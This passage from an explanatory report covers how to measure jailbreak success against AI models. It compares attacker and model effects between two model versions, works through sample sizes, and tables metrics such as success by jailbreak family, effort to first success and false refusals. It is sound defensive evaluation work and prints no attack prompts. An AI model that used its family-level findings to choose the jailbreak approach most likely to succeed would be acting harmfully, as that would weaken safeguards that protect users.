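Chance therefore does not explain the increase, but the new attacker might explain some or all of it. AI4I ran the old attacker on the old model and the new attacker on the new model, but did not test the other two pairings. More attempts with the same pairings would measure the combined effect more precisely, but would not separate the effect of the attacker from that of the model.

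AI4I also changed the scorer that chose which tree-search replies the judges would see. The judges confirmed 59.9% of the flagged tree-search replies on Fable 5 and 93.8% on Fable 5.1. The new scorer may have flagged fewer doubtful replies, in which case it may also have missed some real successes. But Fable 5.1's replies may have been more clearly harmful, since the confirmed share also rose for persuasion, where the scorer did not change, from 54.1% to 71.8%.

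Separating the attacker's effect from the model's would take far fewer than the 15,652 attempts already made. Telling a rate of 2.7% from one of 8.2% takes about 270 attempts per group, according to the formula for statistical power. AI4I could run the newer attacker on Fable 5 with a few hundred randomly chosen requests. A rate near 8% would mean that the attacker explains most of the increase, and a rate near 3% would point to the model. A result in between would need a larger sample. AI4I could start with persuasion, because it needs only one prompt per request and its success rate rose the most.

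### Measures to track together

A single success rate leaves out much of what a team needs to know. *SoK* proposes 14 measures for attacks, defences and judges, including whether an attack gives the same result when repeated. A company that tests every week can manage with fewer:

| Measure | How to count it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Success by family | Successes out of attempts in each jailbreak family | A new weakness that the total hides |
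| Worst family | The highest of those rates, confirmed with fresh tries | The risk from an attacker who knows what works best |
| Effort to first success | The median number of tries per request, up to a fixed limit | A guardrail that still fails but takes longer to break |
| Severity | The number of successes at each level of a fixed scale | A few serious failures among many minor ones |
| Returned failures | Repaired attacks that work again, out of all those retested | Repairs that a later change has undone |
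| Time to repair | Days from confirming a jailbreak until it and its variants fail on the live service | Slow repairs, even if the success rate is low |
| False refusals | Blocked questions in a fixed harmless set | A guardrail that improved only by refusing more |

Suppose a suite has ten jailbreak families with 100 attempts each. From one round to the next, role-play successes rise from 2 to 20, while successes across the other nine families fall from 38 to 20. The overall success rate is 4% in both rounds, but role-play has become a serious weakness.

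Testers can measure effort in tries, dollars or expert hours. Some requests will not succeed within the limit, and the team should record these as "more than 100 tries", for example, because leaving them out would make the guardrail look easier to break. Time to repair has a similar problem, since an average over finished repairs leaves out the jailbreaks that have been open longest. The team can rate severity on a published scale such as Anthropic's draft CJS, as long as it uses the same version in both rounds.

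Measuring false refusals takes as much statistical care as measuring successful attacks. Detecting a rise in the false refusal rate from 2% to 4% with 80% power would take about 1,140 different harmless questions per round, so the retailer's 300 could easily miss it. Asking the same 300 questions every time helps, because the team can see which answers changed. If a new filter halves the attack success rate but starts to block questions about replacing a phone battery, the retailer can decide whether the extra protection justifies those refusals.
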